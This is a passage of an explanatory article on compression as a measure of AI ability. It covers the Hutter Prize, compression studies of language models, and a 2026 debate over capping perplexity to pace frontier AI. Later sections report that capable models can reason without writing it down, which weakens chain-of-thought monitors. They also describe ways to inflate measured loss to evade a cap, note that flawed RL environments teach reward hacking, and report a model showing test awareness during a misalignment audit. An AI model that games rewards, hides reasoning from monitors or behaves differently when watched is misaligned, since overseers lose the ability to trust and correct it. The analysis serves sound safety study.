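It has since lost the lead. In *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) describes a transformer with 163 million parameters that reduced the file to 105,388,353 bytes and took second place in September. The transformer starts from a smaller network, trained in advance, whose 34 million parameters are compressed into 4.33 megabytes, about one bit each. The program copies two trained layers of this network to make twelve, which then continue to learn separately. According to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs for about a week, and by late November a dozen compressors that combine neural networks with other methods could beat it.

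The prize's record is also about 5 megabytes smaller than tufazip's result, even though the prize limits programs to about two days of running time without a GPU. On a file of this size, a clever mixture of methods can make up for having far less computing power.

### The charge for model size

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that the size rule is elegant but excludes the large models that now drive progress. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so the larger model pays for itself only after

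8 × 10^12 / 0.01 = 8 × 10^14 bytes,

or 800 terabytes of text. That is 800,000 times the length of enwik9. On enwik9 itself, the same advantage saves only 1.25 megabytes. A trained model of several hundred gigabytes would score far worse than leaving the file uncompressed.

Hutter agrees that the rule excludes such models, and recommends that large networks learn during compression, as nncp does. Their weights then don't count toward the measured size, but the networks are limited to what they can learn from one gigabyte. Hutter and Branwen therefore disagree largely about what to measure. The prize measures how much a program can learn from a modest amount of text with little built-in knowledge, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Branwen wants a contest open to today's best systems, so that winning it would be relevant to building better ones.

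Branwen proposes to prevent memorisation by testing programs on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would submit frozen programs, and the organisers would run them with a fixed amount of computing power and score their predictions of the next month's or year's changes to Wikipedia. Each program would also receive the current champion's predictions. If the champion gives the next word a probability of 1/4 and the new program gives it 1/2, the new program needs one bit instead of two to encode the word, so it scores one bit. A program that only copies the champion's predictions scores zero, however large it is.

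This would test knowledge of a changing world, such as which articles will soon be out of date, and entrants would not have to relearn what the champion already knows. But a score relative to a changing champion on changing text has no fixed scale, whereas anyone can check a record on enwik9 years later and compare it with every earlier one. Entrants could also edit Wikipedia to make their predictions come true, so the organisers would have to decide which edits count.

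### The organisers' defence

Hutter limits computing power mainly so that the prize rewards ideas instead of spending. One of the most successful early contestants usually tested programs on a 5-megabyte piece of the file, because the best computer available had half a gigabyte of memory and was a twenty-minute bicycle ride away. Hutter excludes GPUs because they favour methods that do many identical calculations at once, which could discourage other approaches.

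He also considered penalizing running time in the score, as Levin's Kt does, instead of setting a time limit. But the penalty for a program that runs for thirty days would be only about 21 bits larger than the penalty for one that runs for a second. That is less than three bytes, which would make no difference in this contest.

In 2006, Mahoney gave another reason for using a small file. He argued that with a much larger collection of text, a program could estimate the probability of a sentence by counting how often it occurs, without learning any grammar. This worry now seems mistaken, since language models trained on vastly more text write grammatical sentences that nobody has written before.

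Critics have objected to lossless scoring since the first week. Steve Richfield complained that the rules would disqualify a program for correcting a grammatical mistake or summarising a clumsy sentence, although both require understanding. Mahoney answers that a contest that allowed inexact copies would need human judges to decide which were good enough. Hutter adds that a program can store an improved text with a list of the original's errors, and that every contestant has to encode the same errors.

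Mahoney also estimated that lossy compression would save little. If an idea can be expressed in 1,000 ways, specifying one of them takes log₂ 1,000, or about ten, bits. But at the current record, a 100-character sentence takes about 80 bits, so those ten bits are an eighth of the total. A program can save some of them by predicting people's wording better, without representing the meaning any better. So lossless scoring, though fair to the contestants, partly measures skill at predicting style.

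### Has the prize influenced AI research?

Branwen writes that the prize has had "almost no visible influence on mainstream AI" in twenty years, except that its files became convenient test data. Bellard called one of these files, enwik8, "widely used" in 2019, and Delétang and colleagues used another, enwik9, as the text in their compression experiments. Some researchers also take up the idea behind the contest. The paper on CompressARC, a program that solves puzzles without prior training, cites the prize.

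Bowery (2024) points out in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* that the winners have worked by predicting what comes next since 2006, long before this approach became fashionable. But the developers of later language models didn't need the prize to give them the idea, because speech-recognition researchers were already judging language models by perplexity, as Mahoney noted when the contest began. The clearest borrowing has been by contestants, who adopted LSTMs and transformers that other researchers had developed for other purposes.

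## Language models as compressors: does better compression mean more ability?

The Hutter Prize counts the size of the program as part of the compressed size, which in effect excludes trained language models. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues measured how well such models compress, both with and without counting the models' own size. The largest was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on books, websites and code.

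### Joining a text model to a coder

Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of text, images and speech. The text was enwik9, the Hutter Prize file. The images were small grey patches of photographs, and the speech came from audiobooks. They split the data into 2,048-byte pieces because the models could read only a short stretch at a time. Chinchilla accepts only text, so they converted each pixel's brightness and each sound sample into a character. At every step the model gave probabilities for the next token, and an arithmetic coder used them to write the compressed file.

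For comparison, they ran two general-purpose compressors, gzip and the stronger LZMA2, along with the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC. The table shows compressed size as a share of the original size.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
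| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

When model size isn't counted, Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, though it was trained on text. The paper's abstract gives lower compressed sizes, 43.4% of the original for images and 16.4% for speech. The small transformer, trained only on the first tenth of enwik9, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Chinchilla's result on text is less impressive because its training data included Wikipedia. Its results on images and speech are better evidence that it can pick up an unfamiliar pattern from a short sample.

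Counting the model's size as part of the compressed size reverses the ranking. Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of parameters make the total 140 times the size of the original text. The small transformer, at only 6.4 megabytes, comes first.

### Should the model's size count?

It is reasonable to count compressed size either with or without the size of the model. If two offices exchange text every day and both already have Chinchilla installed, they only need to send the compressed messages. Compared with LZMA2, Chinchilla saves an additional 14.7% of the original text size, so the savings equal the model's own 140 gigabytes after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. The count without the model therefore measures how well a trained model predicts, including everything it learned beforehand. It is a fair test only on text the model has not memorised.

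Including the model's size in the compressed total, as the Hutter Prize does, removes that loophole. The total then measures how much regularity a method has found in one file, net of the model's size. But knowledge of medicine or French only adds to the total if it doesn't help compress that file, and the best model size depends on the file's length. Delétang and colleagues found that, for each amount of data, increasing the model's size beyond a certain point makes the total worse.

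Jack Rae, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued for another way of counting compressed size in a 2023 talk, *Compression for AGI*. He counted the training code and the loss summed over all of training, but not the finished weights. This is the prequential code applied to pretraining. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes how the sender transmits the training code and then the encoded text, and how the receiver trains an identical copy of the model while decoding the text.

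Suppose the training text has a trillion tokens of four bytes each, or four terabytes, and the loss averages three bits per token over the run. The compressed text takes 375 gigabytes, about 9% of the original. The code might add a megabyte. The number of parameters doesn't count toward the total, so a larger model scores better whenever it learns fast enough to lower the average loss. Ren links this idea to the finding that networks learn simpler mappings sooner, since a pattern learned early saves bits on all the text that follows.

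Rae's count includes everything in the decoder and shows that a huge model can still compress its training data. Bellard's nncp had already compressed Wikipedia this way on a smaller scale.

But the receiver has to repeat the entire training run exactly, which makes the scheme impractical for sending files. The score also measures the training procedure and its data rather than the finished model. Two companies that train on different text cannot compare their totals, and either could lower its average loss by choosing more repetitive text. Researchers who want to compare finished models therefore usually ignore the size of the weights and measure the loss on text the models were not trained on.

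### Compression and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Yuzhen Huang, Jinghan Zhang and two colleagues, compared such losses with benchmark scores. The study covered 31 public models with between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters, and used average scores on 12 benchmarks as its working definition of intelligence. For each of three abilities, the researchers chose a matching body of text from late 2023, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it:

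- for knowledge and common sense, 131 million characters of web pages and five benchmarks;
- for coding, 98 million characters of mostly Python code and three benchmarks;
- for mathematics, 101 million characters of research papers and four benchmarks.

The researchers measured compression in bits per character and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context. They tested only base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into assistants.

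The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. A line fitted to the data was off by about three percentage points in the average score. The correlation was close to −0.95 within each area, and strong for most individual benchmarks. A few million characters of text were enough for a stable result, so compression is a convenient check on benchmarks. Anyone can switch to newer text when a developer may have trained on the old.

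However, the correlation depends on which text is compressed. It weakened considerably when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code, so users need to decide which ability they care about before choosing the text. Huang and colleagues also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because these models seemed to have been trained on benchmark questions and scored higher than their compression predicted.

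Some of the coding results are far from the line:

| Model | Parameters | Bits per character of Python | Average coding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 0.316 | 32.0% |
| Falcon | 40 billion | 0.320 | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | 0.262 | 46.6% |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | 0.255 | 33.8% |

StarCoderBase compressed Python slightly better than the larger DeepSeek-Coder model in the table, but scored 13 points lower. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's training data contained private material resembling the benchmarks, though they could not confirm this.

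Across all the coding models, the score rose by about 2.6 points for each hundredth of a bit saved per character, while the typical error of the fitted line was 4 points. Compression can therefore distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but not two models whose compression differs by a hundredth of a bit per character.

The correlation also does not explain why the two measures go together. Developers who use more parameters, more computing power and better data usually improve both, which is the kind of confounding Bennett described. The correlation also can't be extended to other kinds of compressors, because nearly all of these models were transformers trained to predict the next token of broadly similar text. The Hutter Prize record holder reduces enwik9 to 10.0% of its size, counting the program itself. In Delétang and colleagues' test, a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters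 reached 10.2%, not counting the model's size and using only short pieces of context. The two are about equal by this measure, but nobody would expect the prize-winning program to pass an exam or write software.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Later studies agree that loss predicts ability well when the training data stay the same. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss had the same abilities, even if they differed in size, architecture, training settings or tokeniser. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this finding in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The result fits the coding exceptions above, since DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoderBase learned from different data.

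*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models of several sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. All the runs fell on one curve when benchmark performance was plotted against bits per byte. For five benchmarks, performance meant accuracy. Others, including mathematics and coding tests, were too hard for models of this size, so the researchers measured how many bits the models needed to encode the correct answer. This is a sensible substitute, but it is also a prediction loss, so some agreement with bits per byte is unsurprising.

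Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison on newer coding models and found no clear correlation between compression and coding ability. They then assembled a broader set of benchmarks, covering several programming languages and tasks such as explaining and repairing code, and measured compression on software published between May and November 2024.

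They also gave each model some brief extra training on how to format its answers. StarCoder2-3B left 136 answers empty on one benchmark before this training and one afterwards. A model can evidently predict code well and still fail a test because it doesn't answer in the expected format.

After these changes the correlation was strong again, at −0.956, but it was with the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself. So if saving a tenth of a bit per character doubles the score from 10% to 20%, saving another tenth doubles it to 40%. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. The curve must eventually flatten, since no score can exceed 100%. Neither the line nor the curve can be relied on to predict scores for models well outside the range the researchers tested.

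Even among models trained on the same data, the one that predicts text best doesn't always learn best from new examples. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, and then trained the models further on particular tasks, including six kinds of reasoning problem. For a model with a billion parameters and a long training run, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a value of 0.3 gave better average results on the reasoning tasks after the extra training. Because the researchers changed only this setting, the result is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies' models. The experiments went up to 4 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in much larger models.

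In another case, ability depended on text that the loss didn't cover. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) describes models that were trained further to learn a new language, either with or without English in the new data. The two versions had similar perplexity on the validation text, but the one trained without English soon lost much of its ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. The difference appeared when the researchers measured perplexity on the benchmark answers. The models trained with English soon gave wrong answers lower probability, while their predictions of right answers held steady. A perplexity test can therefore detect this loss of ability, but only if someone knows which text to test.

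### The gzip classifier

If compression were enough for intelligent behaviour, even an ordinary compressor should show some of it. In 2023, Zhiying Jiang and colleagues seemed to find an example in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*. They used gzip to sort texts by topic without training a model. Their method compresses two texts separately and then together. If the joint file is only slightly longer than one of the separate files, the texts have a lot in common. A new text gets its label from the most similar texts in a labelled collection. Jiang and colleagues reported that this method beat BERT, a widely used language model, on five datasets unlike BERT's training data, four of them in languages with few digital texts.

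Ken Schutte, a programmer who examined the published code, found an error in how it calculated accuracy. The method used the labels of the two most similar texts, and when these differed, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. Under this rule, two independent random guesses among four equally common topics would score 44%, compared with 25% for a single guess. With a proper rule for breaking ties, gzip's accuracy fell and much of its advantage over BERT disappeared.

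Juri Opitz then showed that comparing which words two texts contain worked as well as gzip or better, and took less computing time. Gzip shortens repeated strings of characters, so two football reports that share words such as "goal" and "league" compress well together. The classifier is a neat way to detect shared words, but its success was weak evidence that compression produces understanding, even before Schutte found the mistake.

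### Writing the shortest program

Low loss on text shows that a model gives good probabilities, but not that it can state the rule behind the data. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests that ability directly by giving a model a sequence of bytes, written as numbers, and asking for the shortest program that prints it.

One example has 74 numbers, which take 592 bits to store. It includes the run 110, 113, 116, up to 173. In a small programming language designed for the test, a single instruction to count in threes replaces these 22 numbers and takes 24 bits instead of 176. A program for the whole sequence takes 320 bits.

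The test avoids the dispute over model size because the sender doesn't have to transmit the model's weights. The sender needs the language model to find the program, but the receiver needs only the programming language to run it. A wrong program gets no credit for compression, because its score is the length of the original sequence.

Yoran and colleagues tested models on 128-byte sequences from speech recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA, and on artificial sequences generated by random programs. The models, all from 2024, did poorly. GPT-4o wrote a correct Python program for 54% of the text sequences and 45% of the artificial ones. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, did so for 6.5% and 33%.

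Even the correct programs rarely compressed anything. GPT-4o's programs for text were on average almost twice as long as the same text compressed with gzip. In a sample of correct programs for real data, more than 95% merely repeated the sequence, sometimes in a roundabout way. On artificial data, only about 20% did so, and the rest used at least some of the pattern.

The team also trained its own model, with 8 billion parameters, on a million artificial sequences and the programs that produced them. The model solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, with programs a little over half as long as gzip's output, but it solved almost none of the sequences from real data. It had learned to recognise the patterns that one generator produces, much as Sanghi and Dowe's program had learned a few types of IQ question.

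These results don't tell us how the models of late 2026 would do, since they are far better at writing and checking programs. The real-data half of the test is also harder to interpret than the artificial half. A large model can use its weights to exploit the many loose regularities of English in a Wikipedia sentence, but a program of a few dozen bytes has no room for them. For 128 bytes of prose, printing the text may be close to the best that any short Python program can do, in which case copying the sequence is not a failure of reasoning. Longer sequences would leave more room to discover real patterns, but the models of 2024 made more mistakes as the sequences grew.

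### Counting bits for a model with tools

People now often use language models with search engines, checking programs and other software. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the compression score to these combinations. A sender and a receiver share the model, the tools, the task description and a limit on computation. The score is the number of extra bits the receiver needs to reconstruct a target, such as the answer to a question. Qin and Zhang measure a tool's contribution by comparing the average number of bits with and without it.

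If the receiver must reproduce the target exactly, the sender encodes it with arithmetic coding. If any of several outputs would do, the sender has the system try a fixed number of random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. The sender then transmits the seed of an acceptable output, which takes five bits if there are 32 seeds. If no seed works, the sender encodes the target exactly. The sender uses one more bit to indicate which method the receiver should use.

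| Target | What Qin and Zhang added | Bits without it | Bits with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text with each line reversed | A tool that reverses lines | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Moves in online chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Hidden parts of a protein | A related protein as a template | 200.7 per protein | 116.8 per protein |
| Any protein that passes a family test | Feedback on failed attempts | 403.0 per protein | 27.6 per protein |
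| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |

Irrelevant documents saved only 3 bits per answer, so the score distinguishes useful search results from useless ones. In another experiment, the system encoded short stories as summaries from which the receiver could write an acceptable version. Trying 64 summaries instead of one reduced the average from 292 to 128 bits, so the score also depends on how much computing the system may use. Using a stricter judge of what counted as the same story raised the number of bits.

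The measure is most useful when success is very rare. If a tool raises the chance of a correct output from 2^−100 to 2^−10, both success rates look like zero in any practical trial, but the code becomes 90 bits shorter. The measure adds less in other cases, such as the fourth row of the table, where feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. A success takes six bits, while the fallback must have taken more than a thousand bits on average to produce these totals. Nearly all of the reduction in bits therefore comes from fewer failures, which the success rate already shows.

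In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a weaker model drafts an answer, asks a stronger model up to ten yes-or-no questions and revises its draft. The stronger model's replies, at one bit each, closed between 23% and 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier benchmarks, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. If so few well-chosen bits can turn a wrong answer into a right one, a compression score averaged over millions of characters of ordinary text may barely reflect the difference in ability between two models.

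Qin and Zhang call their experiments small and exploratory, with about a hundred games, proteins or questions in each. Their score also does not count the tools, just as the usual score for language models does not count the weights. If a search engine finds a page containing the answer, the code is short even if the model has learned very little. That is reasonable for measuring a whole system, but two scores are comparable only if the task, the computing limit and the standard of success are the same.

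The chess experiment has another problem, which affects any score based on predicting what people did. The list of legal moves saves bits by ruling out impossible continuations, but the target is still the move the human player made. A system that gave a higher probability to a stronger move would need more bits to encode the human's weaker one, so it would get a worse score.

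## Perplexity as a proposed limit on frontier AI

The studies of language models above used prediction loss to compare existing models. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed using it to decide when the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models should stop and wait. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had called in September for companies to "pace" AI development together, meaning to slow it down so that safety research can keep up. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that nobody had yet settled how to measure the pace.

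### The case for common limits

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression, since most other techniques only use what a model has learned by predicting text. If so, a measure of compression can signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Task-specific benchmarks can't do this, and they stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. Perplexity has stayed useful for years, and it works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research that lowers it.

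As evidence, he published the log-perplexities of OpenAI's models after pretraining. OpenAI measured them on some of its internal source code, which it had held out of the training data.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
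| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

The percentages are geometric means calculated from the losses (e^−0.99 is about 0.37). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of what the two companies disclosed. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%, though that percentage has no special meaning. He extrapolated from recent progress and says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be.

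His urgency comes from results in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single thread of the company's internal chat. He thinks a similar burst could come in pretraining research itself as early as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up. Companies now monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study that Pachocki helped to supervise, found that models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down.

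He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to staying above a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit. He doesn't specify the perplexity limit, the other measurements or who would judge compliance.

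The table is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Pachocki matched abilities to perplexities after the fact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. The figures give some reason to expect new abilities below 0.70, but no reason to expect any particular ability or to expect that the new ones will be dangerous.

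Pachocki himself concedes that perplexity doesn't show what a model can do, and he names three other drawbacks. Companies measure it on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. It doesn't capture the large gains that models make by writing out their reasoning, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The unknown floor makes it hard to space the limits sensibly. Part of the loss on source code is unavoidable, because no model can predict every name a programmer will invent. If this floor is 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same drop removes only about a sixth. Near the floor, a small drop in loss could bring a large jump in ability.

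### Equal loss, different scores

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure "an excellent research tool". Researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

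He also considers loss a much better guide to a model's ability than the amount of computing used to train it, which several laws rely on. California and New York apply their rules for frontier models to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Better algorithms had lowered the loss without a matching increase in computing.

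But Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit, mainly because it doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The two companies measure loss on different scales, so the middle column only allows comparisons between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
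| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have had this effect.

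The models with the lowest losses in the table also have the highest scores, and both measures have improved a lot since 2025, so these examples don't show that pretraining has stopped mattering. But other things changed as both measures improved, and the table can't separate their effects from that of better pretraining. The gain in score that accompanies a given drop in loss also varies. According to 机器之心, METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. The rise in capability index scores did not speed up nearly as much.

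### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov tried to separate the two effects with 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each model's log-perplexity before its later training and fitted the equation

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date,

choosing a, b and c to match the scores as closely as possible. The coefficient c estimates how much the score rises in a year if perplexity stays the same. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, and 6.9 / 13.3 is 52%.

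If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A gain of ten points, which now takes about nine months, would take about seventeen. Ivanov points out that halving the speed might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount of slowdown.

The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that it correctly separates the effect of perplexity from that of release date. Newer models tend to have lower perplexity, so the two effects are hard to tell apart with only 19 models. The release date also reflects every improvement that perplexity doesn't capture, including more reinforcement learning, better training examples and longer reasoning. Restricting the analysis to one company's models changed the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

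The estimate may be too low for companies under a cap. Ivanov studied a period in which developers could improve both pretraining and the later stages. If they could no longer lower perplexity, they would probably put more money and people into the later stages, and the gain at fixed perplexity would grow. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning, such as the one from GPT-4o to o1.

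Kaplan's figures suggest that progress at a fixed loss can be fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10.5 points higher at the same loss, so a cap would not have slowed that progress. The gain is equivalent to almost 16 points a year, more than twice Ivanov's estimate, although Anthropic's version of the index may use a slightly different scale.

However, some open-weight developers may owe part of their gains to training on the output of stronger closed models. A cap that limited those closed models would also reduce this source of improvement.

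### The same text in different tokens

A limit on loss per token would treat companies' models differently depending on how their software splits text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models each need 400 nats to encode the same text (a nat is the unit of code length in natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the first company's software splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 320, the models' losses are 400 / 250 = 1.6 and 400 / 320 = 1.25 nats per token, and their perplexities are about 5.0 and 3.5. A rule forbidding losses below 1.4 nats per token would allow the first model and forbid the second, although they predict the text equally well.

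*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raised this problem on the day of the proposal. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit sooner. Three OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens is not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since the two models in the example have the same score in bits per byte. Davidmanheim still thought people seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave their competitors to explain why it needs adjusting.

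Differences in tokenization may also distort OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.859 on GPT-4's scale, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. Mowshowitz reads the nearly flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 as evidence that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. If OpenAI made no correction, pretraining may have contributed more than the curve indicates.

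Converting to bits per byte does not settle which text to use. OpenAI's figure of 0.76 on its own code and Anthropic's 0.237 on other data would not be comparable even in the same units, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

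### The doubt about measuring on code

OpenAI tests its models on source code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that recent models might predict code better because developers now put more emphasis on it in training. If so, the steep fall in 2026 would partly reflect that emphasis instead of a general improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but considers it possible.

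Ivanov tested the effect of this choice on the open models, using three collections of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material) with three datasets in each. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Models that predicted one collection well tended to predict the others well, and the estimate of 52% changed little between collections. Results varied more between individual datasets.

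This is reassuring for Ivanov's regression and suggests that code is a reasonable basis for ranking models in general. It doesn't settle Ord's doubt about OpenAI, because two measures can put a company's models in the same order while one falls much faster than the other. If OpenAI published the same curve for web pages or books, people could see whether the 2026 drop was equally steep there. In the earlier comparisons of compression with benchmark scores, the choice of text also mattered more for particular abilities, such as mathematics, than it seems to for Ivanov's general index.

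### Making perplexity worse on purpose

Developers normally want a low loss, but a cap based on perplexity would give them a reason to inflate it. Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. use the example of a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, and so never writes one. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, however capable the model is.

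Anyone would notice that trick, but milder versions could also work. Suppose a company trained a model to reserve a tenth of its probability at every step for a token that never occurs in real text. The probability of each correct token would fall to 90% of what it was, which would add −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would score 0.785, worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. The company could then block that token whenever people used the model, and the model would perform almost as well as if it had never been trained this way.

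Kaplan is more concerned about choices that don't look like cheating. A company might change how it lowers the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or switch to a different method of generating text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, and the company might have a good technical reason for it. In a small example from Han and colleagues' weight-decay experiments, a setting that raised the pretraining loss also led to better reasoning after further training.

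A company would also lose almost nothing by inflating the loss, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to manipulate in this direction. To make a finished model score badly, a company would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors about what the model can do.

A perplexity cap would use a compression score to show that a model *lacks* an ability, which is harder than showing that it has one. A low loss on new text is hard to fake because the model has to give high probabilities to the right tokens, but a high loss may only mean that nobody has elicited the model's best predictions. The Hutter Prize rules guard against people making compression look better than it is, while a cap on perplexity would need to guard against people making it look worse.

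Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, then train the model further to bring out predictions the company had suppressed, which would probably undo the trick with the useless token. They are less sure how auditors should treat a company that trains on an unusual objective or on data that does lasting damage to the model's predictions, but they expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the rules. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game than perplexity, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be simple.

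### What companies would do instead

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards a riskier way to make models capable. They could take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply far more reinforcement learning. They might even move next-token prediction into the later stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to seek a high score by improper means. 机器之心 reports that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

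As evidence that stronger pretraining can help with safety, Kaplan gives the results of an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
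| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour during the audit. The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the audit compares stronger and weaker pretrained models, while Kaplan's worry is about what happens when a company adds much more reinforcement learning to a weak one.

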